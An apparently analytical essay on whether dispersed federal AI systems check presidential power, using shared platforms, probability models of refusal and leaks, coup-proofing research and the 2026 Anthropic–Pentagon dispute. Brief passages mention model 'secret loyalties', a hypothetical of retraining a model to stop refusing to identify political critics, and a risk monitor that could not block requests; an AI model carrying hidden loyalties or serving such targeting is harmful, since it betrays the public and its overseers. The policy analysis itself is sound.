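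GSA deliberately built the clearest example of a shared system. Its USAi platform offers agencies models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other developers through one chat window, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). Agencies can also connect their own software to the models through one application programming interface (API), and administrators can track use and set requirements through a management console. The platform had 15 agencies in April 2026. By June it had more than 25, and GSA expected another 16 by the end of the year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

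### A supply office and a loan office

An army supply office might use Gemini through GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon arranged, while a civilian agency uses it to summarise farm-loan applications through USAi, which GSA arranged. The two offices would have different log-ins, screens, networks and security approvals, and neither could see the other's files. Yet both would send their text to Gemini for Government, the edition Google offers on both platforms.

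A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the company sets by training. Around the weights sit filters and standing instructions, which the company or the customer can adjust. How far a change spreads depends on where somebody makes it. Assuming that both offices run the same version:

| Change | Who makes it | Army supply office | Loan agency |
|---|---|---|---|
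| Google replaces that version | Google | Affected | Affected |
| GSA alters the settings of USAi | GSA | Not affected | Affected |
| The Pentagon drops Gemini from GenAI.mil | The Pentagon | Switches to ChatGPT or Grok | Not affected |
| Google stops serving the government | Google | Has to switch | Has to switch |
| The loan agency connects its files to the chatbot | The loan agency | Not affected | Model can search the files |

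Suppose the new version tends to treat two people with similar names as the same person, so the supply office misreads its list of contractors and the loan agency confuses two farmers. Both offices get the same kind of wrong answer, which engineers call correlated failure, so neither would discover the flaw by comparing results with the other. The flaw might not reach both offices on the same day, because a supplier may let customers stay on an old version for a while and a military edition can lag behind a civilian one. The secret loyalties that Forethought worries about would spread the same way.

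Suppose the president wants Gemini to stop refusing requests to pick out political critics. He could ask the defence secretary and the head of GSA to press Google, or have somebody call the company directly. If Google changed the weights, that one change would give both offices a more compliant model without any decision by their own staff, who would see the same chat window as before. Google could also limit the change to one platform's filters. But the model would still work only on the text it receives. Somebody at the loan agency would have to connect the loan files and ask for the critics, and the model could not combine those files with the army's records unless somebody joined the two.

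The earlier calculation treated the twenty agencies as independent, which left about a 1 per cent chance that all of them would succeed. Suppose instead that all twenty use one company's model, that the company has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and that there are no other obstacles. Sixteen agencies still succeed on average, but there is an 80 per cent chance that all twenty do and a 20 per cent chance that none does. If four companies serve five agencies each, the chance that all twenty succeed is about 41 per cent, and the chance that none does is well under 1 per cent.

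Those figures favour having several suppliers if the aim is to avoid a government-wide result all at once. But they hold only if each agency stays with its own company. On a platform that offers three companies' models to everyone, the president needs only one of the three to agree. If each company again has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, at least one agrees more than 99 per cent of the time. Companies may watch one another and refuse together, and a substitute model needs testing before it works as well as the original. Still, an arrangement that protects the Pentagon from "vendor lock" also weakens the effect of any one supplier's refusal.

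### Where the separation came from

The Council on Foreign Relations examined the Justice Department's entries in the 2024 inventory and found 240 AI systems serving about 100 to 110 distinct purposes. Fewer than 5 per cent of the systems were department-wide, and almost 70 per cent belonged to a single bureau. The department had twelve systems for reading car licence plates and nine for transcribing recordings. The FBI, the drug agency, the firearms agency and the inspector general each used different plate readers. An FBI analyst working through the evidence in one case might need as many as seven AI tools, and often had to reformat the material by hand to move it between them.

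The Council treats all of this as waste and suggests that it may simply reflect the boundaries between bureaus. It did not investigate why each bureau bought what it did, so its study does not rule out that someone had civil liberties in mind. But separate plate readers for the FBI and the drug agency would be a strange safeguard against the executive, since both answer to the same attorney general. Having twelve systems would slow down a search for one car across the department, but it would do little to stop an attorney general who told each bureau to search its own system.

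The officials now joining systems together also describe separation as an inefficiency. GSA promoted USAi as a way to spare each agency from buying and approving models for itself, and OMB's purchasing memo lists information silos among the things to eliminate. These documents don't discuss whether joining systems would give up a constitutional protection, so the officials presumably didn't think of separation as one.

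Some of the separation is deliberate. The government keeps classified networks apart from the rest to protect secrets from spies and leakers. After Watergate, Congress restricted what agencies may do with personal records, and in 1976 it tightened the confidentiality of tax returns, partly because the Nixon White House had tried to use them against its enemies. A president needs Congress to repeal those laws, but merging chatbots, cloud accounts or plate readers takes much less. For example, an attorney general who wanted to replace twelve plate-reading systems with one would need money and engineers, but probably not a new statute.

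## What does separation add to the work of carrying out an order?

A shortage of money and engineers delays officials who are willing to carry out an order, whereas the president can replace a subordinate who refuses. The loan agency that uses Gemini to summarise farmers' applications can illustrate how much each problem would hinder the memorandum about critics.

### The memorandum at the loan agency

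The president signs the memorandum and an aide emails it to the head of the agency. A White House lawyer might object before the signing, and the agency head might refuse afterwards, but no computer has delayed the order so far.

An agency head willing to carry out the order, or a willing replacement, passes the job to the chief information officer, who runs the agency's technology. The chatbot still has no link to the loan files, and the information officer can ask whether connecting the two needs a new security approval and whether the search breaks the Privacy Act of 1974. That law forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include law enforcement. The answers might take weeks. But the delay lasts only as long as an official insists on getting them, and a more obliging official could sign the approval the same day.

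The administrators who control access to the files then have to open them, usually with help from the supplier's engineers. Technical problems can slow this step. Half the files may be scans of handwritten forms, and the database may list borrowers by farm without the owner's name, so even an engineer who admires the president has to convert the scans and match farms to people. An engineer who dislikes the order can take longer over the same work, and the White House would struggle to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

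Once the connection works, the search takes minutes. The software will carry it out unless its makers trained it to decline such requests or someone set up a filter to block them, and the company can change both the training and the filter.

A loan officer must then act on the results by refusing an application or calling in a loan, and may notice that the farmers on the list have perfect repayment records. This officer is also the person an agency could most easily replace with AI.

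So the technical delay falls almost entirely in the middle of the process, and it happens only once, whereas a person can refuse each new order. After the agency has connected its files, the next order needs no engineering, and the next president inherits the connection.

### Parallel and joined tasks

The other nineteen agencies can go through the same steps at the same time as the loan agency. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency needs 30 days to connect its files. One government team visiting the agencies in turn would need 600 days, but if each agency uses its own staff and all start on the same day, they all finish in 30 days. A single shared system would also take 30 days but need only one team, so separation multiplies the labour by twenty without delaying completion.

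Real agencies would finish somewhere between those dates, because many of them rely on the same contractors. If five teams of engineers had to serve all twenty agencies, the job would take 120 days, but the first agencies served would start punishing critics after 30 days.

Now suppose the president wants a single file on each critic, showing their tax history, loans, benefits and relatives' immigration status, so that his aides can see where each person is most vulnerable. No agency can produce that alone, which makes this a joined task. The tax service files people by taxpayer number, the immigration agencies use their own numbers and the loan agency files by farm, so somebody has to match the records that belong to the same person. Linking twenty agencies directly to one another would take 190 connections, while linking each to a central store would take only twenty, which is why a shared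 platform makes joined tasks much easier. With either design, the file stays incomplete until the last agency delivers, so one slow or stubborn agency can delay it.

Separation therefore obstructs joined tasks much more than parallel ones, but a determined White House can often break a joined task into parallel ones. It could order each agency to send a copy of its records to one office, which would do all the matching. It could also skip the matching, send every agency the same list of names and tell each to find its own pretext for acting against the people on it. That would be cruder than compiling a complete file, but probably enough to frighten people. Some plans require combining records, such as a search for people whose tax returns contradict their visa applications. Separation protects against those plans until somebody copies the records, and the copy remains afterwards.

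### Sixty people who could refuse

In the earlier arithmetic, each agency had an 80 per cent chance of complying, without considering how its staff decided. Now suppose that three people at each agency must agree, for example the head, the information officer and an administrator. Each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. These figures are also invented.

Each agency then complies with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.512²⁰, or about 1.5 in a million, but the chance that at least five comply is 99.6 per cent.

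If all twenty agencies instead share one system guarded by three people, the order has a 51 per cent chance of working everywhere and a 49 per cent chance of working nowhere. On average, about ten agencies comply under either arrangement. If the president needs every agency, separation cuts his chance of success from 51 per cent to almost zero, but if he needs only five, and any five will do, separation raises it from 51 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

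That is a problem for the dispersal view, because audits and frozen grants from five agencies would be enough to silence many critics at the other fifteen. The same applies to force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

The table varies the assumptions.

| Who has to agree | All twenty agencies comply | At least five comply |
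|---|---|---|
| Three people at each agency | 1.5 in a million | 99.6% |
| Three at each, with refusers replaced once | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Three at each, with refusers replaced twice | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| One person at each agency | 1.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Nobody | 100% | 100% |
| Three people guarding one shared system | 51% | 51% |

The president's power to replace people who refuse weakens the protection most. On average, twelve of the sixty people refuse. If their successors are just as likely to refuse, the president needs only about fifteen dismissals in all to get sixty people who agree. He would probably choose more willing successors. But dismissals take time and attract attention, and the law may still protect some of the administrators.

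Having fewer people at each agency also weakens the protection. With one person at each agency instead of three, full compliance is still unlikely, but thousands of times more likely. If AI did the work of all three, every agency would comply, even with twenty separate systems.

The least realistic assumption is that people decide independently, since all sixty would read the same news and the same opinion from the attorney general. Suppose instead that they share a mood, which is equally likely to be compliant or defiant, and that each person refuses with probability 0.05 if the mood is compliant and 0.35 if it is defiant. The average probability of refusal is still 0.2, but the chance that all twenty agencies comply rises to 2.3 per cent, about 15,000 times the earlier figure, and the chance that at least five comply falls to 84 per cent.

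A parallel task is most likely to fail if people across the agencies become more willing to refuse at the same time. If everyone refused with probability 0.5, the chance of finding five compliant agencies would drop to about 10 per cent. A court ruling or a public resignation might change that many minds at once, but putting the agencies on different software would not.

Separation also helps by increasing the number of people who know about the order. If each person who handles it has a 2 per cent chance of telling a journalist, the order leaks about 6 per cent of the time when three people know and about 70 per cent of the time when sixty do. Even if everyone else agrees to carry out the order, one person can leak it, and dismissing that person afterwards does not make it secret again. For the memorandum about critics, this may be separation's most useful effect, provided that publicity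 leads somebody with power to act.

Separation protects mostly by increasing the number of people whose help an order requires. Separate systems need separate administrators, who can refuse the order or tell others about it. Twenty agencies could keep separate databases and still lose that protection if one contractor held the passwords to all of them.

### A rogue official, an intruder and a president

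Separation hinders an official who cannot give orders to other agencies far more than it hinders a president. Suppose an administrator at the loan agency has a private grudge and wants an enemy's tax, pension and immigration records. Loan-agency passwords do not open those files. If three people guard each set of records, all nine must agree, and the chance of that is about 13 per cent on the figures above. In practice it would be much lower, because strangers have no reason to obey a loan administrator. The administrator also cannot dismiss anyone who refuses. A president who wants the same records has a 69 per cent chance of getting them after replacing refusers once and 93 per cent after replacing them twice.

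An outside intruder doesn't need anyone's agreement, so the main obstacle is the technology. A password stolen from the loan agency opens that agency's files and little else, so an intruder who wants twenty agencies' records may need to break in twenty times. This is a good reason to keep networks separate, though a flaw in a cloud service or model that many agencies share would reduce the number of break-ins needed.

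Separation protects well against administrators and intruders. On the dispersal view, it also protects against the president, the one person who can direct all twenty agencies at once. Research on armed forces can help check this, since many rulers have deliberately divided the forces they command.

### Why rulers divide their own armies

Rulers who fear a coup often set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias alongside the regular army, so that if one force turns on the ruler, another will fight it. This practice is called counterbalancing. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria combined parallel armies with several internal security agencies.

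The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested whether this works. De Bruin (2021), in *Mapping coercive institutions*, catalogued 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, recording who commanded each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. Using an earlier version of such data and sixteen case studies, De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Those rulers did not face fewer attempts, however, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Soldiers may resent the new force, or rulers may create one when they already expect trouble. De Bruin could not rule out the second explanation, as Emily VanMeter explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

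The finding that counterbalancing makes coups fail is reasonably well supported, but it depends on which forces researchers count. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) lists studies that disagree on the details. Powell found in 2012 that the number of effective ground forces made no significant difference to coups, but that the presence of paramilitaries reduced both attempts and successes. Böhmelt and Pilster found that the risk of a coup falls until there are two equally strong forces, then rises again.

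For the argument about AI, why coups fail matters more than how often they fail. De Bruin considered two explanations. Plotters in a divided military may be unable to coordinate because the commanders of separate forces seldom meet. Or members of a force outside the plot may resist because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. Twelve of the sixteen coups she studied failed, and the evidence from the cases supported the second explanation much more strongly.

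Incompatible databases make it harder for agencies to coordinate, but they give nobody at the loan agency a reason to resist. If De Bruin's result carries over, difficulty coordinating is a weaker restraint than a reason to resist, which has to come from staff having something to lose or a law to rely on.

Counterbalancing also protects the ruler because the forces check one another while he commands them all. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin called it crucial that the additional forces report to the regime outside the military chain of command. Jin adds that the overlapping agencies watch the army and have their own lines of communication to the leader. A president with twenty agencies is in the same position. If one agency head plots against him, he can use the other nineteen, but none of the agencies has the job of stopping the president.

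Dictators seem to understand this. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) finds that they divide their forces further after surviving a coup, though the effect is moderate. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes how Muammar Gaddafi did this. After a failed coup in 1980, he armed "revolutionary committees" and created several overlapping paramilitary units, one of them under his own son. After another failed coup in 1993, he relied only on one of those units, the Jamahiriyyah Guard, to protect the regime.

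A ruler can also turn a new force on the public. François Duvalier of Haiti set up the Tonton Macoutes as a counterweight to the army. According to *Only 4 democracies have created paramilitary police squads since 1960* (De Bruin, 2026), they became his main instrument for detaining, torturing and killing ordinary Haitians. Because he had several forces, Duvalier could use the most loyal one and did not need the army to take part, just as a president who needs any five agencies can use the five most willing.

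Armies are an imperfect guide to federal agencies. Most coups happen in dictatorships, and De Bruin said in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that her book covers countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. The book also leaves out self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally attacks the courts, the legislature or an election to keep or expand power. A self-coup is much closer to capture by a president than other coups are.

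Data on self-coups are thinner and less consistent. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) uses a narrower list of 31 and finds that only two of the seven in presidential democracies succeeded. Seven cases are too few to settle the success rate. Both teams say the leader fails when soldiers, or allies in his own party, refuse to go along, and neither explanation depends on how many separate forces he had.

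Some research suggests that division might at least make those refusals more likely. *The More Fragmented the Better* (Lutscher, 2016) examines nonviolent uprisings between 1975 and 2006, when rulers needed their forces to suppress crowds. Forces were least likely to defect in countries with about two effective armed organisations, and more likely to defect in countries with only one or a great many. This suggests that a highly divided government might contain more people willing to break away.

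Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argues that whether divided forces stay loyal depends on why the ruler divided them. A ruler who fears a coup often keeps his units poorly trained and suspicious of one another, and soldiers in such units abandon him when an uprising looks likely to win. A government that divides its forces so that each can specialise gets better-equipped soldiers, who expect to win and therefore stay loyal. Dworschak tested this on 144 campaigns of resistance in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. In countries with very little risk of a coup, moving from no specialisation to a medium level cut the predicted chance of defection in a given year from 76 per cent to 14 per cent. Where the risk was high, specialisation probably made defection more likely. The 76 per cent is the model's estimate for an extreme case, and defections occurred in only about 22 per cent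 of the years with data. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

Federal agencies look much more like Dworschak's specialists. Congress created a tax service and a loan agency because taxes and loans are different jobs, and it gave neither the job of checking the president. A counterweight would have to answer to someone other than the president, and since *Slaughter* Congress has had few ways to put one inside the executive branch.

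## What happened when the president told every agency to stop using one company's AI?

The president does not command the companies that sell AI to the government, and their contracts can forbid uses that the law would allow. In February 2026, a dispute over one such contract led Trump to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's AI. The order was a parallel task, because each agency could carry it out alone with its own administrators.

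### Two restrictions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace its usage policy with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

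Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the restriction on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was too unreliable for them and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing laws. Some of the surveillance he objected to might therefore be legal, so a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him.

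Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that Anthropic wanted a say in approving operations. Lin found no evidence of this beyond the two restrictions themselves and a December 2025 meeting where, by Michael's account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A military could fairly object to that, since an officer in the middle of an operation would not want to call a supplier for permission.

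On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" terms. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

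### The order of 27 February

At 3:47 on the Friday afternoon, Trump posted an order on his social network directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War". News organisations disagreed about which agencies this covered. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* treated the six months as a concession to the Pentagon, while Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) treated them as applying to civilian agencies too. Most civilian agencies acted without waiting for clarification.

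A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Lin reconstructed what happened next from the agencies' alerts and emails. Some of the dates and substitutes come from Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) and from reporting by Satter and Rozen.

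| Agency | First steps on record | Date | Substitute named |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Claude on USAi, ended its OneGov deal | 27 February | Other models on USAi |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked staff access | About 27 February | None |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | About 27 February | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Rejected a request to authorise Claude | 28 February | None |
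| Treasury | Announced an end to all use; Claude gone within the week | 2 March | None |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use | 2 March | None |
| Health and Human Services | Told staff it would disable Claude | By 2 March | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| State | Began cancelling contracts, switched its chatbot | By 3 March | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | 3 March | None |
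| Energy | Paused nuclear-security work that used Claude | Early March | None |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | Early March | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Ordered staff to remove Claude from its website | Early March | None |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Claude | Early March | None |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | 5 or 6 March | ChatGPT, Grok |

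Thirteen civilian agencies with separate networks, budgets and administrators began to obey within about a week. Most of the orders Lin held unlawful came within hours of the president's post. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "per POTUS". The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called the department's substitute outdated, so State Department staff accepted a worse tool to comply quickly.

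The government compiled this record for a lawsuit, and it shows what agencies ordered better than what their staff did. It would not show, for example, that an administrator took two weeks to change a firewall rule. Lin also judged that five of the thirteen (Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the securities regulator and NASA) had taken only interim steps. Other agencies that Anthropic sued had done nothing relevant, perhaps because they had no Claude to remove. But no agency head in the record refused, and several publicized their compliance. The treasury secretary reposted Trump's order with his own announcement, and GSA said it "stands with the President".

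Officials had little reason to resist. Government lawyers later described the removals as "internal IT housekeeping", and an administrator told to block a website would probably have seen the order the same way. Claude was also easy to replace at most civilian agencies. FedScoop reported that staff had used it for tasks such as chatbots at NASA, coding at the Treasury and drafting at the personnel office. Other companies' models could do these tasks too.

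The General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, and the several agencies using that platform all lost access at the same moment, whatever their own officials thought. In this case, agencies sharing a platform complied with the order faster, though those with their own arrangements complied soon after.

Hegseth's order also affected companies that do not answer to the president. A partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Judge Lin later held that Hegseth had no legal power to order such a boycott, but the companies had already reacted.

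### Seven months at the Pentagon

Claude was much harder to remove from defence networks. The Pentagon used it through Palantir's Maven system, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), and other contractors had built it into products they sold to the government. Defense One reported before the ban that replacing it could take several months or longer. Hegseth's post therefore required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, even though it also called the company a security risk, and he did not explain the contradiction.

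The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates his memo to 5 March and the appeals court in Washington dates the order to 6 March, so the deadline fell at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Palantir's share had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He expected to finish by the end of the month. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed that Anthropic had "already been replaced" and that this had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

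The Pentagon took about seven months to do what the Treasury did in a week. Claude was slow to remove because so much classified work depended on it, a case of the shared model layer described earlier. Technology therefore delayed a presidential order, but through concentration rather than dispersal. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". If that work had already been divided among four suppliers, removing one would have been quicker. The Pentagon now uses several, so the next supplier to refuse its terms should be easier to drop.

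Michael also said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems, but blamed this mainly on the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to email.

### Where the ban loosened

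Anthropic sued on 9 March, ten days after the order. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Her ruling restored the situation that existed before Trump's post, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 3 April, GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and put Claude back on its platforms, which showed that a single office could restore access for many agencies as easily as it had removed it.

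By then all thirteen civilian agencies had acted on the order. Lin's injunction reversed the ban 27 days after the post, which is fast for a court but slow compared with blocking access through a firewall rule. Splitting AI across agencies had not delayed the ban.

The administration was also regaining interest in Anthropic for its own reasons. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around the same time, according to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had started deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products were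 a danger to its systems.

Those deployments probably followed a change of mind at the top, since the White House was itself negotiating with the company and drawing up the rules. It is less likely that agencies were acting independently, as the dispersal view would predict. The injunction and the government's interest in obtaining Mythos came within two weeks of each other, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed to the improvement in relations.

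### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two statutes, which meant challenges in two different courts. Anthropic went before Lin in San Francisco to challenge the label under a 2010 law about sabotage of military computer systems. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

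On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She held that Trump's order and Hegseth's measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing first, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Nobody disputed that the company could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The remaining argument was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and the Pentagon's evidence for distrusting the company was mostly its public statements.

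The paperwork also indicated that the stated risk was a pretext. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic's claim most directly relevant to presidential command was that neither the Constitution nor any statute let Trump tell every agency to stop using a supplier. Lin held that the company had not shown this. She ruled against eight of the civilian agencies and the Pentagon because the order punished speech and allowed no hearing. If Trump had announced in neutral language that the government was settling on two other suppliers to save money, the agencies could have dropped Claude just as quickly, and Anthropic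 would have had a much weaker case.

The appeals court, however, sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, it voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that having Claude in its own and its contractors' systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

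The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry applies even if Anthropic has no secret access, since a model might also stop by declining a task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

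The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's boycott, while the appeals court's lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

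By the time the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude, so even a win for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude on its networks. Entanglement had delayed the replacement by more than six months, roughly as long as the case took. Lin's injunction would not have kept Claude on those networks either, because both sides accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

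### What a supplier's terms can stop

Anthropic's restrictions were written promises, and the company could not check compliance by reading what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to search for American protesters, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone told the company.

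Such terms can still matter because they give a government lawyer a reason to object, and they force a buyer who wants the forbidden use to either break the contract or ask for a new one. The Pentagon asked for a new one, and after months of private talks the dispute became public. Without the restriction, there would have been no negotiation to report, and the public might not have known that the question had come up. The restriction therefore helped make the question public, as any one of the sixty people in the earlier arithmetic could have done by telling a journalist.

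The Pentagon still got what it wanted elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Many employees at these companies sided with Anthropic, and 38 people working at leading AI companies supported it in a brief to Lin's court, but their employers kept selling.

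The case against suppliers having this power is serious. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer (2026), writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with worse motives could use the same power to veto policies that voters had chosen.

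The argument is strongest when the government has only one supplier. Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped the Pentagon from doing something lawful only if no other company would help, and several would. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with the switch to another supplier. The government is in a good position to refuse terms it dislikes, so it didn't need to punish the company as well. Lin made roughly the same distinction between refusing a company's terms and punishing it.

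The punishment may still discourage other suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Government lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen. A company with many private customers can survive such a fight, but a contractor that depends on federal work probably could not. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

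If every Pentagon contract follows Hegseth's January order, the check that suppliers provide will disappear without anyone having to punish one. A company that has agreed to all lawful uses can object only to uses that the executive's lawyers consider unlawful.

### Removing a tool and using one against people

The case favours the command view on the simplest prediction. The president told every agency to make the same change to its AI, and most did so within days, while the Pentagon was late for technical reasons. Having separate systems did not slow any agency down. A company's refusal, a judge's ruling and the Pentagon's heavy reliance on a single model did limit the order. Only the last of these was technical, and it delayed the order without changing the result.

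The case is also closer to the memorandum about critics than it first appears. Lin found that the order was itself punishment for criticism, carried out by many agencies at once. More worryingly, the officials who blocked Claude may not have seen it that way, since each was asked for only one small, ordinary act that became punishment in combination with the others.

But a defender of dispersal can fairly reply that separate systems were never meant to make software hard to remove. An administrator can block a chatbot in a few minutes without any data. The memorandum would require the loan agency to connect its files and then get loan officers to act on the names. The Anthropic case involved none of that work, so it cannot show how much of it would have stalled. Staff who would happily swap one chatbot for another might also resist an order to find out their neighbours' political opinions.

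It also mattered who the target was. Anthropic learned from two public posts who was punishing it and why, and it had the money to file two lawsuits on the tenth day. A farmer who lost a loan after an undisclosed search would have no such posts to show a judge.

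## What happened when agencies were told to open their data to one another?

Agencies could drop Claude without giving one another any records. A year earlier, Trump (2025) had told agency heads in *Executive Order 14243* to remove the barriers between their data stores. The best-documented exchange that followed was between the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. In this joined task, ICE had a list of people and the IRS had addresses, but the two sets of records did not fit together.

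### Why the records were apart

Congress has sometimes kept records apart on purpose. In 1965 a committee led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data centre that would combine statistical records from the Census Bureau, the IRS, Social Security and other agencies to give researchers better data. At House hearings the following year, critics warned that the combined files could become a dossier on every citizen, and Congress never funded the centre.

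The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers a "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that fits its reason for collecting the record. Another lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their work. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match certain databases by computer, and an independent check before they cut off anyone's benefits based on a match. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does little for most of the people ICE was looking for.

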